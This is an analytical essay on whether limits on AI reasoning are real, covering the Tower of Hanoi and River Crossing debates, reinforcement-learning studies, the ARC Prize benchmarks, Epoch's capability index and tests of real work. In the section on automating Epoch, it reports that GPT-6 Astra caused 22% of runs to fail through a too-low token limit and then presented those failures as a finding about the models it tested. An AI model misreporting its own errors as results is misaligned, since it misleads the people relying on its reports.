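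Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out a clear error. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the models still got zero for not solving it.

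Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested the ability to write out long answers more than reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models' output limit, but 8 discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. Cutting answers short can't explain the wrong moves that Apple's checking program found early in some of them.

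When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models succeeded almost every time, using under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. The program is a textbook example, so the models may have recalled it. The result still shows that they knew the method, so it is less surprising that including it in the prompt did not help.

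In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around 8 discs, so output limits did not fully explain the failures.

The criticism held up much better on River Crossing. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes almost 200 trips. The versions it found hardest had just four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle with a longer solution isn't necessarily harder. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and nobody is separated from their agent. That routine doesn't work with a boat for three, so the solver has to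 search for a sequence of trips.

### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse does not require a sudden change in the model. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of finishing a puzzle with *T* moves is

*P*(all correct) = *p*ᵀ

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
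|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi with 99% accuracy, its success rate falls from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight, much like the collapse that Apple found. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% delays the collapse by three or four discs. A model could therefore apply the same method at every puzzle size and still appear to reach a limit on its reasoning.

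Researchers had used this kind of argument against language models before. Merrill and Sabharwal summarise *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) as finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. According to Lawsen, the paper also argued that errors must accumulate as these chains get longer. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and the argument works only if a model can't notice and correct its mistakes.

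An uncorrected mistake can invalidate every later step in a solution. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with 7 discs. At move 23 it broke the rules by placing disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. It continued with invalid moves, and its output ended after move 63 with a false claim that the puzzle was solved. The correct solution takes 127 moves for 7 discs and 63 for 6.

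The formula does not explain Apple's findings that models write less reasoning on harder puzzles and make their first mistake earlier when there are more discs. But the eight-disc limit describes models from the first half of 2025, and it is poor evidence of a permanent barrier. Models have since written proofs of open problems in Lean, some of them many thousands of lines long, and a model can keep fixing a proof until the checker accepts every step. This feedback stops errors from accumulating, but it is available only where a program can check the work.

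### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Another possible limit comes from training. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never finds a correct answer to a problem. It might therefore only bring out what the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared the pass@k scores of base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely but had not added new ones.

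Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained version solves it in 60%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once, so the gap almost disappears. If the base model could never solve the problem, the gap would remain however many attempts it had.

Large values of *k* can overstate a base model's reasoning ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model can thus get credit without finding a valid solution. Contamination can also close the gap between base models and those trained with reinforcement learning, because a base model can already produce answers it has memorised. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500.

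Shojaee and colleagues ran a similar comparison, giving reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts the same total number of tokens. The two performed about equally on MATH-500, but the reasoning models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. The lead may have grown because the newer problems require more reasoning, or because fewer of them were in the training data. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which favours the second explanation, contamination. On Apple's own puzzles, reasoning models kept their lead at medium sizes even when the ordinary models could make many attempts, which suggests that extra attempts cannot always replace training.

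Another reply is that early experiments stopped training too soon. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. Longer training could make such problems solvable in stages. A solution that the base model would find once in a million attempts will probably never appear in a short run. If practice on easier problems raises that chance to one in a hundred, the model will find the solution and training can reward it.

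No finite number of failures proves that the base model had zero chance of success, so this evidence can't show that a solution was entirely new. The difference between zero and a tiny chance also matters less than it seems. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including any proof short enough for it to write. If training turns a one-in-a-billion proof into a likely one, the model gains a useful ability that it didn't have in practice before. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about what short training runs did to the models they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training can achieve.

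### How the ARC Prize founders changed their position

When François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize competition in 2024, they doubted that larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chollet defines as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems. The line "They're confusing skill and intelligence" appears at the top of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. In Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, Knoop said, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed."

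At the end of 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called ARC-AGI-1 the most important unsolved benchmark in AI because it measured the ability to handle new tasks rather than skill that developers can prepare in advance. Within weeks, the preview of o3 scored 88% on it.

By December 2025 the founders accepted that reasoning models had some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which ARC Prize (2025) called "non-zero fluid intelligence". It ranked the invention of written reasoning with that of the transformer. But it also argued that "Current AI reasoning performance is tied to model knowledge", whereas human reasoning is not. On this view, AI can reliably automate a task if the model has enough knowledge of the field and a program or person can check the results. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, so the founders expected progress there.

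Chollet and colleagues were more pessimistic about invention. In January 2026 they wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. They also wrote that AGI would need new ideas, including a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

The contrast with people is overstated. Skilled scientists with web access answered only 34% of GPQA questions outside their own field, so human reasoning also depends heavily on what a person knows. The founders' claim is more convincing for tasks that need no specialist knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple games even though OpenAI says it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about graphs. The colour names in Gemini's reasoning also suggest that familiarity with ARC material contributes to its performance.

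But scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize had expected to require new ideas, rose within months. Faisal reports that by December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on the Standard harness.

The founders' main doubt is now whether AI can invent. According to Faisal, they say that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally, and that this draws on the same goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration as ARC-AGI-3. Their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and is meant to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

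| Date | What the founders thought was missing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The ability to solve tasks nobody can prepare for | Models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and later on ARC-AGI-2 |
| December 2025 | Reasoning that does not depend on knowledge | Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to between 81% and 100%, depending on the harness |
| December 2026 | Inventing new ideas | ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027 |

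### Can the knowledge claim still be tested?

Changing position after new results is normal in science, and ARC Prize says openly that it redesigns its benchmarks as AI improves. But nobody has a measure of how well a model's knowledge covers a task, apart from how well the model does on it. A defender of the claim can therefore explain any success by saying that the training covered the subject and any failure by saying that it didn't, which means the claim doesn't predict either result.

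Researchers could avoid this by estimating coverage first. They could search an open model's training data for material related to several kinds of task, and use the amount they find for each to predict the order of the scores before running the tests. Good results on tasks with almost no related material would count against the claim. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test, because its designers avoided familiar games and kept most of the new ones hidden. The high scores are evidence against a strong version of the claim, that a model can't reason at all about unfamiliar things. They don't rule out a weaker version, that knowledge of similar games helps a lot, because nobody outside the companies knows how many such games the models had practised on.

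In 2024 Chollet also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a criterion ARC Prize still quoted a year later. This is testable in principle, though the result depends on how hard people look for such tasks. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), the newsletter writer Alberto recognised this problem and asked how many more versions of the benchmark could follow.

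Alberto remains sceptical, writing that "we are still quite far from AGI" and that "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated". He argues that AI is very good at problems like those in its training data and struggles with others. He bases this partly on the claim that people reliably score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores only 48%. He also predicted that reaching 50% would depend more on better supporting software than on greater intelligence. This was partly right, since scores rose sharply with the Provider Adapter, but GPT-6 Astra passed 50% without it.

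A reader commenting under the article goes further, arguing that ARC-AGI can only refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence, so even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant". The reader appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. But Popper also thought that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it, so a high score on a fair test must earn the claim some credit.

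Other sceptics object to the systems' design. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) doubts that "the underlying architecture will lead us to human-like intelligence", however advanced the models become. The article repeats Chollet's complaint that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry's focus to language models. Case and Danger argue for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which people can read and check. Their proposal is meant to make systems cheaper and more reliable, and it doesn't depend on language models having a fixed limit.

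ARC-AGI-4 could clarify the dispute or make it harder to settle. Ordinary people could do the tasks in earlier versions, which gave a simple reference point. But most people rarely have an idea that is new to everyone, so a test of invention could be hard for them too. A low score would then not show that models lack something people have. It would help if ARC Prize tested people on the same tasks first and stated in advance what result would change its view.

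## The case that the gaps close with scale and computing

Many AI developers would attribute the early low scores on these tests to too little training, too little test-time compute or poor tools, and would expect scores to rise by a predictable amount as these inputs improve. Predictability separates this view from that of sceptics such as Chollet, who also expect scores to rise, but only once somebody finds the missing ideas.

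### Which inputs outsiders can isolate

Test-time compute is the easiest factor to isolate, because testers can run the same model at several reasoning settings. They can also isolate the effect of tools by running the same weights with different software, which raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

Training is much harder to study because a new commercial model usually differs from the previous one in size, data and training methods at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also notes that figures for training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The clearest public evidence on size predates reasoning models. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low even as developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold.

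### What extra computing buys from one model

When the preview of o3 took ARC-AGI-1, raising the spending from about $200 to $20,000 per puzzle halved its failures, from 24% to 12%. If failures kept falling at that rate, then

failure rate = 24% × (cost per puzzle / $200)^(−0.15)

because 100^(−0.15) is about one half. The next halving, to a score of 94%, would cost $2 million per puzzle, and the one after that $200 million.

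Two data points can't establish the shape of a curve, but other models also show diminishing returns. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's results typically level off as its reasoning time increases. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10 points between its low and high settings but only 5 between high and maximum.

Changing the model had a far larger effect. The newer DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the preview's better score at a millionth of the cost. It almost certainly used far less test-time compute, so extra compute can't explain the result.

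### The falling cost of a fixed score

The price of running models on ARC-AGI-2 has fallen almost as sharply. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 result less than eight months later, at about 1/390 of the cost per puzzle. The amount of computing used probably fell by less, because these are retail prices and GPT-5.2 Pro was a premium product.

Costs fell more slowly on a test of ordinary programming. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of the 63 runs, which cost $146 in total. Fable 5.1, released about three months later, succeeded in 58, at a total cost of $75.

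The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability is also falling, by an estimated factor of 44 per year in one version of the calculation in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. This supports the view that gaps close quickly, but the estimated reduction comes from better methods and data rather than more computing. The estimate may also not apply to the most advanced models, because developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models.

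### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because models score near zero on it at first and near the maximum soon afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

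score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores rise steeply with capability if the questions are all about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

Software then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

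Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a new one 160, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Capability | Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | almost 100% | 88% |

Capabilities can rise in equal steps while scores on a new benchmark barely move at first and then jump. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough, and a score near zero is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. Few models had yet done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks.

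A single overall score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Barry and Lee (2026) gave Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher on software engineering (167).

### A trend of 14 points a year

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release, starting in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without extended reasoning.

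| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

Epoch AI used the first four of these models to fit the line, so only the last two test its predictions. Both scored above the line. Its 90% prediction interval for early November was about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2's score at the upper edge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that some people expect AI's contributions to AI research to speed up progress, but caution that this score is a single data point.

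Scores can also change after a model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166 between mid-September and late October. A gain of two or three points is about two months of progress on the trend.

The change of slope in 2024 is a bigger problem for the claim that progress is predictable. Extending the line for earlier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, would have given an expected score of about 146 by November 2026. That is 28 points too low, a gap equal to two years of progress at the newer rate.

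Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up in three of four measures of progress. Within the same few months, developers increased test-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and began having models write out their reasoning, so the effects are hard to separate. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, WeirdML, is a programming test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. It showed no such speed-up, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

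### The 4% forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4

In February 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a play-money market on the forecasting site Manifold, gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They thought 60% to 70% was the most likely range. The chance was still 4% in May, by which time GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% and all models together had solved 20 of the 48 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

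The corrected answer key explains much of the surprise. At least 29 of the 48 old problems needed no repair. If the marking program had rejected correct answers to the other 19, even a perfect model would have scored only about 60%. A model needed 44 points to reach 90%, including at least 15 from those 19 problems. The traders' 4% was therefore not obviously too low for the old test. Under the same assumption, Astra, which missed one problem on the new version, would have scored 58% to 60% on the old one.

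How much progress also beat expectations depends on the measure. Using the midpoint of each range, the May forecast averages about 67%, which is 29 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's original score. On the corrected test, GPT-5.4 Pro would probably have scored near 70%, and Astra scored 28 points higher. By that measure, the traders predicted the amount of progress almost exactly, and their whole error came from the repairs to the test.

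The traders expected the share of unsolved problems to fall by about half, from 62% to 33%, but on the corrected test it fell by more than 90%, from about 30% to 2%. The last problems on a test are usually the hardest, so progress was probably faster than the traders expected, even though correcting the test made their error look much larger.

### Equal scores at unequal cost

Chollet's definition of intelligence suggests an objection to all these curves. A model that matches people's scores only by using far more resources has not closed the gap in efficiency. Manifold's rules reflect a similar concern, since they count a result only if the computing costs no more than people's wages for the same work.

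| Resource | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Money, ARC-AGI-2 | $7 to $9 per test grid | $0.04 per puzzle (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Money, ARC-AGI-3 | About $14 per game | About $340 per game (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Actions, ARC-AGI-3 | Median of successful players | Fewer on 96% of levels (GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter) |
| Words met beforehand | About 150 million by age 20 | Several trillion |

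Whether the gap in cost has closed depends on the task, while Astra has overtaken the typical player on actions. Models still train on more than 10,000 times as many words as a person takes in, assuming the person hears or reads 20,000 a day, and the rising scores don't show that this gap is shrinking.

Defenders of scaling can reply that a word count leaves out most of what people learn from, including sight, touch and whatever evolution built in. They can add that the amount of data may matter little in practice, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over millions of users. Neither reply shows that models learn efficiently. CompressARC does learn from very little data, but its scores are low.

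A more direct test is whether a model improves with practice. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game, so Astra's later success on it doesn't show whether newer models also learn from one game to the next.

Some kinds of efficiency are improving along with scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

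### Whether the gains reach ordinary work

High test scores may also fail to carry over to useful work. To check this, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

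Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% of the points on the marking scheme. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none of six models met the standard for employees, although two of them topped the ECI.

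Scores fell sharply when the data company Mercor extended a public test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Grok 4.6 dropped from 86.0% to 61.8%, and Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five leading models on the original test but the highest on the extended one. The scores may have fallen because the added tasks are harder, but the change in ranking suggests that the public scores are a poor guide to which model is best at such work.

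Scores on realistic work are also rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a paid project is at least as good as a professional's. The best result was 2.5% when the test came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the models don't account for all of the improvement.

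Another reply is that a model that only partly succeeds may be closer to being useful than it looks. If a report must meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of its reports will be acceptable. If the model meets each requirement 95% of the time, 60% of its reports will be acceptable. Hong and colleagues expect models to reach the standard on more tasks as they improve, and they dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 already did it acceptably most of the time.

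But the remaining failures may be the hardest to fix. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement, which a program can't easily mark during training. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that most tests of paid work use self-contained tasks, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

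Forecasts for this kind of work predict slower progress than the benchmark trends might suggest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an earlier test on one researcher's job, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that needed a complete rewrite. The researcher gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article well enough by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

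### Why "scale" is hard to refute

The narrow version of the case for scale is that larger models trained in the same way will close the gaps. ARC-AGI-1 is evidence against this, because scores rose quickly only with reasoning models. The broad version also counts more test-time compute, reinforcement learning, better data and better tools as scale. It fits the results much better, but it includes most of what a sceptic would call a new idea. It is also hard to disprove, because a defender can credit scale for any rise in scores and attribute any lack of progress to inputs that were still too small.

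The ECI trend can't settle this, because it plots scores against dates rather than computing. It also doesn't closely match growth in computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, whereas progress on the index sped up. Total capacity is a rough measure of the computing used for any one model, and new hardware may take time to affect scores, but the mismatch suggests that methods account for much of the progress.

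To test the narrow version fairly, a developer would train several models of different sizes on the same data with the same method, then run them with the same tools and test-time compute. Before testing the largest model on a new benchmark, the developer would predict its score from the smaller models' scores. If the score fell well short of the prediction, the developer couldn't blame differences in data or tools.
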